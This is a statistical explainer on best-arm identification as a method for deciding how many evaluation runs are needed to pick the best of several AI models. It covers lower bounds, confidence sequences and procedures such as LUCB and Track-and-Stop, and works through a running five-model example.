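# How many evaluation runs it takes to pick the best AI model: best-arm identification and its limits

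## Model selection as a sampling problem

Best-arm identification is the branch of statistics that studies how many samples it takes to find, with a stated probability of error, the option with the highest average result. A team choosing one of several AI models to deploy faces this problem. It can run each candidate on test tasks and score the outputs, but scores vary from task to task and every run takes money or somebody's time, so the team has to decide how many runs to make before it picks.

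The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best candidate and its closest rival, so halving the gap requires about four times as many runs. The resulting guarantee applies only to the distribution of tasks from which the team drew the test, so it does not extend to other tasks that users may bring later.

Evaluators commonly compare models by running every candidate on every test item, which is expensive. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) cite a cost of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. An agent whose behaviour varies between attempts needs several such evaluations. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) study translation systems scored by human annotators and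 argue that testing all models equally wastes effort on those that are clearly behind. Both groups treat choosing a model as a best-arm problem.

### Arms, runs and gaps

The vocabulary comes from casinos, where a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pulls arms to learn which pays best. Here an arm is one candidate, meaning a model together with its harness (the software that gives it tasks and tools), its settings and its token limit (the cap on how much text it may process or produce). The same model with double the token limit is a different arm, since it may score differently. A run, which bandit researchers call a pull, is one scored trial of one model on one task or prompt. A model's mean score, μ, is its average over the whole distribution from which the tasks come. The team never observes μ, only the average of the runs it has made so far. The gap, Δ, is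 the difference between the best model's mean score and another model's.

Most research on bandits concerns a gambler who wants to win as much as possible while learning which machines pay best, and who therefore avoids weak machines. When a model answers badly in testing before deployment, the team loses only the cost of the run. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, describe a similar case, in which a company tries several versions of its website for a limited period and then keeps one. The company accepts losing some profit during the trial, provided the trial is short.

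The running example has five candidate models, A to E. Each run scores 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it fails. The team accepts at most a 5 percent chance of naming the wrong model (error probability δ = 0.05). The true mean scores, which the team doesn't know, are 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, so A is the best and B to E trail it by 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points.

### Procedures and guarantees

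A procedure for choosing the best model consists of a sampling rule for which model to run next, a stopping rule for when to stop, and a decision rule for which model to name as best. All three can use the scores collected so far. The simplest procedure rotates through the five models, stops after 1,000 runs of each, and names the one with the highest average. An adaptive procedure might drop E after 200 runs and use its remaining runs on A and B. Choosing the highest average usually works well enough as a decision rule, and most of the research is on sampling and stopping rules.

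Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) state the guarantee precisely in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. A procedure is δ-correct if it stops with probability one and the model it names, â, differs from the best model, a\*, with probability at most δ, or P(â ≠ a\*) ≤ δ. This must hold whatever the true means are, as long as one model is strictly best. The requirement excludes a procedure that always names A without a single run, which would always be right in the running example but always wrong if B were better. A δ of 5 percent applies to the procedure as a whole, so if a hundred teams followed it, each on fresh runs, on average at most five would name the wrong model.

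Exactness is expensive when two models are nearly equal, and often pointless, since few teams would mind deploying a model a fifth of a point worse than the best. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a tolerance, ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's mean score must lie no more than ε below the best. This is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". With ε = 0.06, naming B in the running example counts as correct. (Terminology varies: Garivier and Kaufmann write "δ-PAC" for the exact guarantee, where ε is zero.)

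An older, similar guarantee is weaker because it only requires a procedure to find the best model when that model leads all the others by more than ε. Any procedure with the PAC guarantee also meets the older one, but a procedure that meets the older one may not have the PAC guarantee. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) points to counterexamples in which several models are within ε of the best, and a procedure with only the older guarantee can miss all of them with probability greater than δ. A team using an existing procedure should check which guarantee it has.

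Both kinds of guarantee belong to the fixed-confidence setting, in which the team sets δ in advance and samples until the evidence suffices. The number of runs is therefore random. "Sample complexity" usually means its expected value, though Even-Dar and colleagues count the worst case. In the fixed-budget setting, the team sets the number of runs in advance, so it needs no stopping rule, and tries to minimize the probability of error. Tolochinsky and colleagues and Zouhar and colleagues both work with fixed budgets, as most evaluators have to. The theory for this setting is less developed. Qin (2023) noted in *Open Problem* that researchers had fully worked out the fixed-confidence sample complexity for very small δ, but that the corresponding question for fixed budgets remained open.

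### Four tools from probability

A score of 0 or 1 with mean μ has variance μ(1 − μ). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. Model A has variance 0.21, so its average over 100 runs has a standard deviation of √(0.21/100), or 4.6 percentage points. Model B's average has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which is more than the 5-point gap the team is trying to detect. After 100 runs each, B has a higher average than A about one time in five.

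Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a bound that doesn't require knowing the mean or the variance. For n independent runs with scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the average exceeds the mean score by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same bound holds for falling short by t or more. With 1,000 runs and t = 0.05, the bound is exp(−5), about 0.7 percent. It is conservative because it holds for every distribution of scores in that range; for model A the true probability is closer to 0.03 percent. The one-over-gap-squared law comes from the square in the exponent. To halve t at the same error probability, the team needs four times as many runs, because nt² must stay the same.

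Any of the five models' averages may be misleading, so the risk of error has to be calculated across all five. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. If each average has a 1 percent chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one of the five is misleading is at most 5 percent.

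Suppose the team runs all five models equally often. It can pick the wrong one only if A's average falls at least 2.5 points (half the smallest gap) below A's true mean, or if some rival's average rises at least 2.5 points above its own. By Hoeffding's inequality, limiting each of these five errors to a 1 percent chance takes n = ln(100)/(2 × 0.025²), or 3,685 runs per model and 18,425 in all. The union bound then limits the chance of a wrong pick to 5 percent. If B's mean score were 0.675, halving the gap, each model would need 14,737 runs. The simplest procedure of Even-Dar and colleagues uses the same reasoning, with the tolerance in place of the gap. This approach is crude because the team has to know the gap or choose a tolerance before it starts, and because it runs E, which trails A by 20 points, as often as B.

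KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) gives a finer measure of difficulty than the gap. It measures how quickly samples from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. For 0-or-1 scores with true mean x and a rival hypothesis y, the formula is

kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Suppose model A's true mean is 0.70 and a team wants to distinguish it from 0.65. Each success raises the log odds of 0.70 against 0.65, and each failure lowers them. The average increase per run is the divergence kl(0.70, 0.65) = 0.0056. Starting from even odds, the team needs a total increase of ln 20, about 3.0, to reach odds of 20 to 1, which takes around 530 runs. If the alternative were 0.50, the divergence would be 0.082 and about 36 runs would be enough. That gap is four times as wide and needs about a fifteenth as many runs, close to the sixteenth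 expected from the square law.

The law is only approximate because the same gap is easier to detect in some parts of the scale than in others. Between 0.99 and 0.94, also 5 points apart, the divergence is 0.033, and about 90 runs suffice, compared with 530 before. A model that almost never fails produces steady scores, so a few failures are strong evidence. For 0-or-1 scores, Kaufmann and Garivier state that the divergence always exceeds twice the squared gap. Divergences also determine the fewest runs that any δ-correct procedure can use.

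### Origins

In the middle of the twentieth century, agricultural and clinical researchers could test whether several grains had the same mean yield, or several drugs the same mean effect, but concluding that the means differed did not tell them which was best. Hong and colleagues trace the question of how to find the best to a 1949 paper by Paulson, and the early procedures to Bechhofer and Gupta in the 1950s. Statisticians called this field ranking and selection. Bechhofer introduced the idea of a smallest difference worth detecting, an earlier form of the tolerance ε. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour brought the question into the bandit literature with PAC guarantees, in a 2002 conference paper and a fuller 2006 version.

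### What the guarantees assume

The calculations above need four things to be true, and AI evaluations put pressure on every one of them.

Runs of the same model must be independent, each a fresh draw from the task distribution. Tolochinsky and colleagues point out that working through a fixed benchmark without repeating items violates this requirement, because each item used changes what is left to draw. They also define a model's mean as its average over the benchmark's items. If the model always answers a given item the same way, running every item gives that mean exactly, but the items are still only a sample of the tasks users will bring. Related tasks cause more trouble, because ten questions about one document may provide much less information than ten questions about ten documents.

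Each model's mean score must also stay the same throughout the test. If a provider updates a model halfway through, or the team repairs its harness, the later runs belong to a different arm. Scorers can also change over time, and the basic version of Zouhar and colleagues' method assumes that its human annotators do not. The order of the items matters too when models receive different numbers of runs. If the hard items come first, a model that the team drops early has faced a harder test than the models that remain.

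Garivier and Kaufmann assume that one model is strictly best, as do Tolochinsky and colleagues. When two models tie for first place, there is no difference for further runs to detect, so a procedure that continues until it finds one may never stop. A positive tolerance avoids this problem because either tied model is then a correct choice.

Finally, the score has to measure what the team cares about, on tasks like those the model will be used for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring a model's behaviour in deployment from a safety test. The sample must be large enough to separate signal from noise, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and a good result must reflect a property of the model that carries over beyond the test items. Best-arm identification addresses the first condition and assumes the other two.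 If the scorer in the running example gave credit for confident wrong answers, the team could make all 18,425 runs and identify the highest-scoring model with 95 percent confidence, even though another model was correct more often.

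## The fewest runs any reliable method can use

The crude calculation for the running example asked for 18,425 runs. A better procedure needs fewer, and Garivier and Kaufmann proved a limit to how many fewer. For every δ-correct procedure, and every set of true means with a single best model,

E[runs] ≥ T\* × kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The first factor, the characteristic time T\*, depends only on the models' true means and is about 786 in the running example. The second factor depends only on the allowed error probability δ and equals 2.65 when δ is 0.05. Any δ-correct procedure therefore needs at least about 2,080 runs on average in this example at this δ, however it chooses which model to run next.

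### Telling two worlds apart

The proof compares the true world with an imaginary one. In the true world A is best, so a δ-correct procedure names A with probability at least 0.95. In the imaginary world B's mean score is 0.71 and the other four models are unchanged. B is best there, so the same procedure must name A with probability at most 0.05. The team can tell which world it is in only from the scores, so the procedure has to collect enough of them to produce this difference in probability.

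Kaufmann and Garivier measure the evidence by how far the scores raise the log odds of the true world against the imaginary one. Each run of model a adds the KL divergence kl(μₐ, λₐ) on average, where μₐ is the model's mean in the true world and λₐ is its mean in the imaginary one. Runs of a model whose mean is the same in both worlds add nothing. The choice of which model to run next also adds nothing, because the procedure bases it on past scores and follows the same rule in both worlds. The expected total is the sum, over all models, of E[Nₐ] × kl(μₐ, λₐ), where Nₐ is the number of runs of model a. Wald's lemma shows that this holds even though the number of runs is random.

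To find how large this total has to be, reduce the whole record of the test to one yes-or-no answer: did the procedure name A? Throwing information away cannot make two worlds easier to tell apart, so the full record holds at least as much evidence as the answer alone. "Yes" has probability at least 0.95 in one world and at most 0.05 in the other, and the divergence between those two probabilities is 2.65. Therefore

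Σ E[Nₐ] × kl(μₐ, λₐ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) put the inequality in this form in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*. The figure of 2.65 can also be read as the average final log odds in favour of the true world, for a procedure that starts from even odds and stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 for either world. Odds of 19 to 1 are a log odds of 2.94. The procedure ends at +2.94 the 95 percent of the time it is right and at −2.94 the 5 percent of the time it is wrong, which averages to 2.65.

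The inequality gives a minimum number of runs for each model. If the imaginary B is only just better than 0.70, each run of B supplies evidence of kl(0.65, 0.70) = 0.0058, so a reliable procedure has to run B at least 458 times on average. Similarly, raising C, D or E just above A shows that they need at least 117, 53 and 30 runs, respectively. Lowering A to just under 0.65 shows that A needs at least 471, which brings the total to about 1,130 runs. Kaufmann and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind, but it is too low because each imaginary case used to derive it changes only one model.

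### The hardest alternative

A world that changes two models can be harder to rule out. In one such world, A and B both score about 0.675, with B slightly ahead. Each score is half as far from the model's true mean as before, so by the square law a run of either model gives about a quarter as much evidence, 0.0014 instead of 0.0057. Runs of both models now count, but ruling this world out takes about 1,860 runs of A and B together, twice as many as the one-at-a-time argument required for these two models.

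Garivier and Kaufmann's advance was to use all the imaginary worlds at once. The inequality holds for every world in which A is not the best, so it holds for the one in which evidence builds up most slowly. Which world that is depends on wₐ, the share of runs that the procedure gives to each model a. For given shares, A and one rival have the same mean in that world, equal to the average of their true means weighted by their shares, and the other models keep their true means. This gives one candidate world for each of the four rivals, and the one with the least evidence against it determines the bound.

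The last step is to choose the shares. A procedure that gives B too few runs leaves the world where B is ahead hard to exclude, and one that spends nearly everything on A and B leaves C in doubt. The best shares make the evidence against the hardest world as large as possible:

1/T\* = max over w of [ min over λ of Σ wₐ × kl(μₐ, λₐ) ].

So 1/T\* is the average evidence per run against the hardest alternative when the runs are ideally divided. A procedure that divides its runs less well needs more of them, so the bound holds for every procedure. A procedure can reach the bound only if its runs follow the ideal shares.

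### How the best allocation divides the runs

In the running example, the ideal split of the minimum 2,080 runs gives about 940 to A (45 percent), 920 to B (44 percent), 135 to C (6.5 percent), 57 to D (2.7 percent) and 31 to E (1.5 percent). With these shares, the evidence that A beats E builds up exactly as fast as the evidence that A beats B. Garivier and Kaufmann show that the optimal shares always balance the evidence this way, since otherwise the team could move some runs from a comparison with more evidence to one with less.

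The leader receives the most runs because each run of A makes all four comparisons more precise, while a run of B improves only one. Barrier, Garivier and Kocák (2021), in *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits*, derived the shares for normally distributed scores with equal variances. The leader's share is the square root of the sum of the rivals' squared shares. It is at most a half and, with K models, at least 1/(1 + √(K − 1)), which is a third for five models. When scores are 0 or 1, the leader doesn't always receive the most runs, because the variance changes with the mean. In Garivier and Kaufmann's example of three models with means 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, the second-best model receives 42 percent of the runs and the best receives 39 percent.

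The square law explains why close rivals need more runs, but the effect here is stronger. B trails A by half as much as C does and needs almost seven times as many runs as C, rather than the four times the law predicts. This is because the uncertainty in a comparison comes from both models' averages. After 940 runs, A's average is far more precise than the comparison with C requires, so C's average can be rough, while the comparison with B requires both averages to be precise.

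How unevenly the runs should be divided depends on how the rivals' mean scores are spread out. For normal scores with means 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, Barrier and colleagues find that the top two models should together receive 95 percent of the runs. For 0-or-1 scores with means 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, where four rivals are bunched behind the leader, Garivier and Kaufmann give shares of 34, 25, 18, 13 and 10 percent.

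If each of the five models in the running example instead receives a fifth of the runs, the same inequality gives a minimum of about 4,650 runs rather than 2,080. A team that rotates through these models therefore needs more than twice as many runs as it would with the best allocation, even if its stopping rule is perfect.

### Two models

With only two models the optimization is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the scores are normal with variance σ² and the gap is Δ. The evidence per run against the hardest world is w₁w₂ × Δ²/(2σ²), which is largest when each model gets half the runs. It then equals Δ²/(8σ²), so T\* = 8σ²/Δ². Scores of 0 or 1 have variance close to 1/4 when models succeed about half the time, and for them

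T\* = 2/Δ².

For a 10-point gap, T\* is 200. Multiplying by 2.65 gives a minimum of 530 runs in total, or 265 per model. The minimum total rises to 2,120 runs for a 5-point gap, 13,250 for a 2-point gap and 53,000 for a 1-point gap.

Kaufmann and colleagues also derive the exact formula for 0-or-1 scores, and it never gives more than 2/Δ². The two nearly coincide when the scores are close to 50 percent, and the exact figure falls with the variance towards either end of the scale. For 0.70 against 0.65 the minimum is 1,860 runs. For 0.90 against 0.85 it is about 920, less than half the figure near 50 percent. An evaluator comparing two strong models on an easy benchmark can therefore detect a given gap with fewer runs, although the models may well be closer together there. (Failure rates near zero are a separate problem, since the gap between two such rates can't be larger than the rates themselves.)

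Some graders give marks on a continuous scale, and one model's marks may vary more than another's. If the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, Kaufmann and colleagues find that T\* = 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/Δ² and that each model should receive runs in proportion to its standard deviation. A model with a standard deviation of 0.4 should be run twice as often as one with 0.2. Splitting the runs equally would take only 11 percent more runs in this example, and never takes more than twice as many. For two models with 0-or-1 scores, unequal shares save very few runs.

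### Five models

More rivals mean more worlds to rule out. The worst arrangement, for a given gap to the runner-up, is one in which all the rivals are tied. With K models and normal scores, Barrier and colleagues' formulas then give

T\* = 2σ²(1 + √(K − 1))²/Δ².

With five models, the leader receives a third of the runs and each rival a sixth. For variance 1/4, T\* is 4.5/Δ², so a 5-point gap requires at least 4,770 runs and a 2-point gap at least 29,800. Equal rotation does fairly well here, raising the 5-point figure only to 5,300, because no rival is far enough behind to need far fewer runs than the others.

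The table gives the minimum expected number of runs, over all models together, for a 5 percent error probability.

| Gap between the best model and its closest rival | Two models scoring near 50 percent | Two models, the better one at 90 percent | Five models near 50 percent, four rivals tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 530 | 265 | 1,190 |
| 5 points | 2,120 | 920 | 4,770 |
| 2 points | 13,250 | 5,180 | 29,800 |
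| 1 point | 53,000 | 19,900 | 119,000 |

Barrier and colleagues prove that, for a given gap to the runner-up, T\* for any five models lies between the two-model value and the value for tied rivals, shown in the first and last columns of figures. If the variance is 1/4, a team that knows only that its runner-up trails by 5 points can therefore put the minimum between 2,120 and 4,770 runs. With that variance, the means of the running example would give 2,370, which is close to the lower end because C, D and E are so far behind. The exact figure is lower, at 2,080, because A and B score well above 50 percent and so have a variance below 1/4.

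Once there are many tied rivals, the minimum grows roughly in proportion to their number. If the best of ten models leads nine tied rivals by 5 points, finding it takes at least 8,480 runs. With 100 such rivals, the minimum is about 64,000.

### Confidence costs less than resolution

The allowed error probability δ affects the bound only through kl(δ, 1 − δ), which is close to ln(1/δ) for small δ and so grows slowly as δ shrinks. The value of kl(δ, 1 − δ) is 1.76 for a 10 percent error probability, 2.65 for 5 percent, 4.50 for 1 percent and 6.89 for 0.1 percent. For two models near 50 percent with a 5-point gap, the minimum rises from 2,120 runs at 5 percent to 3,600 at 1 percent and 5,510 at 0.1 percent, so an error probability fifty times smaller requires 2.6 times as many runs.

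Making the gap fifty times smaller would multiply the minimum number of runs by 2,500. Lowering the error probability has a much smaller effect. With a 5-point gap, an error probability of one in a million requires at least about 11,050 runs, fewer than the 13,250 needed to separate two models 2 points apart with 5 percent error. A team that can't do enough runs therefore gains little by accepting a somewhat higher risk of error. Raising the error probability from 5 to 10 percent cuts the minimum by a third, while raising the smallest gap the test must detect from 4 points to 8 cuts it by three quarters.

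### The worst case over all means

T\* depends on the true means, which the team doesn't know before it starts. An older kind of bound avoids them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, considered procedures with the PAC guarantee for a tolerance ε. They proved that for every such procedure there is some set of means on which its expected number of runs is at least of order

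(K/ε²) × log(1/δ).

Their hard case has one model slightly ahead of many tied ones. In each alternative case, one of the tied models is better than the leader. Because any of them could be the best, the procedure has to run each one about 1/ε² times, multiplied by the confidence term. Even-Dar and colleagues had already found a procedure that needs only this order of runs whatever the models' true mean scores are, so nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

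The formula shows how the number of runs grows but is of little use for estimating the actual number. Mannor and Tsitsiklis state it for δ below about 0.0046, and the constant in their proof is tiny. For five models, a tolerance of 5 points and an error probability of 0.1 percent, their result guarantees only that some set of means requires more than about 22 runs. *On the Problem of Best Arm Retention* (Chen, He and Zhang, 2025) extends the range of δ. It proves that for tolerances up to 1/8 the order is ((K − 1)/ε²) × log((K − 1)/(Kδ)) for nearly every δ at which the problem is not trivial. The logarithm reaches zero at δ = (K − 1)/K, which is 80 percent for five models, where picking a model at random is enough.

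Unlike a bound based on T\*, a worst-case bound needs only K, ε and δ, so a team can work out how the number of runs will scale before it has run anything. But the worst-case bound treats every rival as if it were close to the leader. In the running example, it would allow as many runs for E as for B, whereas the best allocation gives E 31 runs and B 920.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis's second theorem does depend on the means. Each model adds about one over its squared gap to the bound, but never more than 1/ε², because the procedure doesn't have to resolve differences smaller than the tolerance. The bound leaves out models with very low means. Kaufmann and colleagues sharpened this result and gave explicit constants for δ up to 0.15. With a tolerance of 6 points, so that both A and B are correct choices, their formula gives a minimum of about 330 runs for the running example. That is much lower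 than 2,080, partly because the task is easier and partly because the formula is again based on changing one model at a time, which makes it loose.

### What the bound does not promise

A budget just above the lower bound may still be too small. Barrier and colleagues simulated several procedures on their example with means from 0.9 down to 0.4. At a 10 percent error probability, the lower bound was 1,476 runs, and the procedures used between about 3,100 and 4,700. At 0.001 percent, the bound was 9,669, and the procedures used 11,400 to 13,800. The ratio of runs used to the bound falls as the error probability δ shrinks, which is in line with the theory. Garivier and Kaufmann's own procedure, Track-and-Stop, provably matches the bound only in the limit as δ goes to zero, and an evaluator working at 5 percent is far from that limit.

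The bound also applies to the average number of runs over many repetitions of the test. A single test may stop well before or well after the figure in the table, so a team that budgets exactly the minimum can expect to run out often.

The bound also doesn't apply to a team with outside knowledge, because it covers only procedures that stay reliable whatever the means are. If a team knows that one of two models scores 0.525 and the other 0.475, but not which is which, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a sequential test needs only about a quarter as many runs on average, roughly 530 instead of 2,120. The test has to rule out only one alternative, in which the two scores are swapped, and that swap changes each model's score by the full gap instead of half of it. Weaker knowledge also helps. A team that is certain the gap is at least 5 points can run each model about 540 times, 1,080 runs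 in all, and choose the one with the higher average. If the team is right about the gap, it will pick the worse model at most about 5 percent of the time. If the gap is really 1 point, the same test picks the worse model more than a third of the time, and the procedure includes no check that would reveal the problem.

Not knowing the gap also requires extra runs that T\* doesn't count. *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (Chen, Li and Qiao, 2016) notes that the lower bound is not tight when δ stays fixed and the gaps shrink towards zero. According to results that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, the number of runs must then grow like (1/Δ²) × log log(1/Δ), slightly faster than 1/Δ². Between a 5-point and a 1-point gap, the extra factor rises by about 40 percent, while 1/Δ² rises twenty-five-fold.

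When the gap is exactly zero, T\* is infinite and a test may never stop. Garivier and Kaufmann (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Sequential Tests for Overlapping Hypotheses*, conclude that finding the exact best model "is not really well-posed" and that finding a model within a positive tolerance of the best is the more natural goal. Allowing a tolerance makes the theory harder, because the short argument that compares two worlds with different right answers no longer gives the exact minimum number of runs.

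## What working procedures cost

Most practical procedures with a proven guarantee use several times the minimum number of runs. The comparison below assumes a 5 percent error probability and the hardest arrangement for a 5-point gap, in which model A scores 0.525 and its four rivals all score 0.475. The minimum is then about 4,770 runs in total. The counts below are calculated for a typical test, in which each model's average score is close to its true mean when the procedure stops.

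### A fixed sample for a known gap

A team that knows the best model leads by at least 5 points can run every model n times and name the one with the highest average. B beats A only if the difference between their averages, which should be about 5 points in A's favour, comes out at zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to that difference, limits the probability to exp(−nΔ²). Adding the four rivals gives 4 exp(−nΔ²), and setting this equal to δ gives

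n = ln(4/δ)/Δ².

That is 1,753 runs per model, or 8,765 in all. The crude design in the first section needed 3,685 per model because it required every average to be within 2.5 points of its true value. Bounding the difference between two averages takes fewer runs because the two are rarely off by that much in opposite directions at once.

Because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, even 1,753 runs per model is more than the team needs. By the normal approximation, that many runs gives a true chance of a wrong pick of about half a percent, and 935 runs per model (about 4,670 in all) would be enough to keep it to 5 percent. This total is slightly below the 4,770 minimum, which doesn't apply to a team that knows the gap.

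### Why repeated checks need wider intervals

A team that doesn't know the gap will want to check the scores as they arrive and stop once the leader is clear. If it uses ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals, it loses the guarantee, because each interval has a 5 percent chance of being wrong at one planned look and every further look adds another chance of error. The team also stops when the intervals seem decisive, which is when a misleading one does the most harm. With ten equally spaced looks at two equally good models, a nominal 5 percent test falsely finds a difference about 19 percent of the time, and with unlimited looks it is certain to find one eventually.

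In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking on simulated leaderboards of six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. When the researchers checked the results 200 times, two standard methods produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30 and 51 percent of simulations. With a single planned check, the error rates were 3.3 and 3.6 percent, so the repeated checking caused the excess. The error rates over 200 checks fell to 4.6 and 11.7 percent when the models differed by 0.4 points.

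A confidence sequence solves the problem with intervals wide enough to be all correct together, at every number of runs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest construction divides δ among all possible looks. After n runs of a model, the interval extends on either side of its average by

r(n) = √(ln(4Kn²/δ)/(2n)).

By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the model's true mean lies outside this interval after exactly n runs is at most δ/(2Kn²). The sum of 1/n² over all n is about 1.64, so these bounds add up to about 0.82δ across all run counts and all K models. The team can therefore check after every run and stop at any point.

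### Successive elimination

Even-Dar and colleagues built a procedure on such intervals. It runs every remaining model once per round, then drops any model whose average is at least 2r(n) below the leader's, so that their intervals no longer overlap. It stops when one model remains. If all the intervals are correct, A's upper limit is above A's true mean and every rival's lower limit is below it, so A is never dropped. The chance of a wrong pick is therefore at most δ.

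With a 5-point gap, A's lead typically reaches 2r(n) when the radius r(n) shrinks to 2.5 points, which takes about 20,700 runs per model. The total is about 103,500 runs, nearly twelve times the fixed sample. Even-Dar and colleagues' original radius is about √2 times as wide and would need about 43,800 runs per model.

Loose confidence bounds account for all the extra runs. Requiring two separate intervals not to overlap, rather than testing the difference directly, doubles the number of runs. The rest comes from the logarithm, which is 25.9 here compared with 4.4 in the fixed design. The n² factor inside it, which allows the team to check the results any number of times, contributes 19.9 of the 25.9. This correction is larger than necessary because the averages after 10,000 and 10,001 runs are nearly identical, but the union bound counts each as a separate chance of error.

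A team can recover most of the loss by planning fewer checks. If it compares differences between models and checks once every 100 runs per model, at most 100 times, it needs ln(400/δ)/Δ² runs per model, about 3,600, or 18,000 in all. The tradeoff is that a test that reaches 10,000 runs per model may end without a winner.

Elimination saves much more when the rivals are spread out. In the original running example, with gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, successive elimination typically drops E after about 990 runs per model, D after 1,870 and C after 4,570. The total across all models is about 48,800 runs, less than half the total when the rivals are tied.

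The procedure never reconsiders a model it has dropped, so a rare mistake can add a great many runs. If it drops A by bad luck, it is left with four tied models and may never stop. Its guarantee on the number of runs therefore holds only with high probability and does not bound the average number.

### LUCB

Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, avoided this with a procedure called LUCB ("lower and upper confidence bounds"). It keeps every model available until the end. Each round, it runs the leader, which is the model with the highest average, and the challenger, which has the highest upper confidence limit among the rest. It stops when the challenger's upper limit is less than ε above the leader's lower limit. A wrong choice requires at least one incorrect interval, so the guarantee holds for any sampling rule, and the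 team chooses the rule only to save runs.

The original version of LUCB, LUCB1, uses a very cautious radius, √(ln(5Kt⁴/4δ)/(2u)) for a model with u runs in round t. With tied rivals, the leader gets half the runs and each rival an eighth, and the intervals typically separate after about 182,000 runs. With successive elimination's radius, LUCB needs about 92,000, roughly half as many. Switching from equal rotation to LUCB while keeping the same interval saves only about a tenth of the runs.

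LUCB1 also has an explicit bound on its expected number of runs, 292 H ln(H/δ) + 16, where H is the sum of one over the squared gap for all the models, and the leader's gap is measured to the runner-up. In the example H is 2,000, so the bound is 6.2 million runs, more than thirty times the typical count. The bound is this high because the proof adds up several worst cases that rarely occur together. A planner who used it as a forecast would wrongly conclude that the test was impractical.

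### Track-and-Stop

After each run, Track-and-Stop, from Garivier and Kaufmann, calculates the shares of runs that would be best if the current averages were the true means, then runs the model furthest below its share. An unlucky start could make a good model look weak and leave it with too few runs to correct that estimate, so the procedure first runs any model that has had fewer than about √t of the t runs so far. This rule matters when rivals are tied, as they are here, because without it there is a positive probability that the test never ends.

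The stopping rule is a likelihood-ratio test. For the leader a and each rival b, it measures how much better the scores fit their separate averages than a single average shared by both models:

Z = Nₐ kl(μ̂ₐ, μ̂ₐᵦ) + Nᵦ kl(μ̂ᵦ, μ̂ₐᵦ).

Here N is the number of runs, μ̂ is a model's average score so far, and μ̂ₐᵦ is the pooled average of the two models' scores. Z measures the evidence against the hardest alternative world from the previous section, using estimates in place of the true means. The test stops when Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) for every rival. Suppose each of the five models has had 1,000 runs, with averages of 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B. Z is then 2.5, well below the threshold of 13.6.

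In the example, Z typically reaches the threshold at about 27,500 runs, when the threshold is 15.3. The allowed error probability contributes 3.0 of this, the four rivals 1.4, and continual checking 10.9, which is the only part that grows with t. As δ shrinks, ln(1/δ) comes to dominate the threshold, and the ratio of runs used to the lower bound slowly falls toward 1. The procedure uses 5.8 times the lower bound at a 5 percent error probability, and still uses 1.9 times the lower bound at one in a million.

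The stopping rule reduces the number of runs more than the allocation does. Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold is valid for any sampling rule, so a team can rotate through the five models and apply the same test. That takes about 30,800 runs, compared with 103,500 for successive elimination with separate intervals. When the rivals are tied, dividing the runs according to the ideal shares reduces the total by only another 3,300.

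Allocation matters more in some of their simulations, which use a 10 percent error probability. With means of 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40, Track-and-Stop averaged 3,968 runs, compared with 4,516 for an elimination procedure using the likelihood-ratio test. Versions of LUCB and elimination with separate KL-based intervals averaged 8,437 and 9,590 runs. When the leader scored 0.30 and four rivals scored between 0.18 and 0.21, Track-and-Stop averaged 1,370 runs and likelihood-ratio elimination averaged 3,078. In that case the leader should get about a third more runs than its closest rival, but elimination runs the last two models equally often.

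These simulated counts are lower than the proven guarantee requires because they are based on a smaller threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ). Garivier and Kaufmann say this threshold is not yet allowed by theory, though it was still conservative in their simulations. With the proved threshold, the first problem would take about 13,500 runs. In the five-model example, the smaller threshold would reduce the typical count from 27,500 to about 9,600.

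### Optimal rates with large constants

Researchers often compare procedures by the order of the number of runs they need, ignoring constant factors. By that measure, Median Elimination, which Even-Dar and colleagues used to match the worst-case lower bound, is optimal. In each round it runs every remaining model equally often and drops the half with the lower averages. The best model is dropped only if about half of the others have higher averages, so the chance of losing it doesn't grow with the number of models. The total number of runs is of order (K/ε²) ln(1/δ). Equal sampling needs (2K/ε²) ln(K/δ) runs, which grows faster with K because of the extra ln K.

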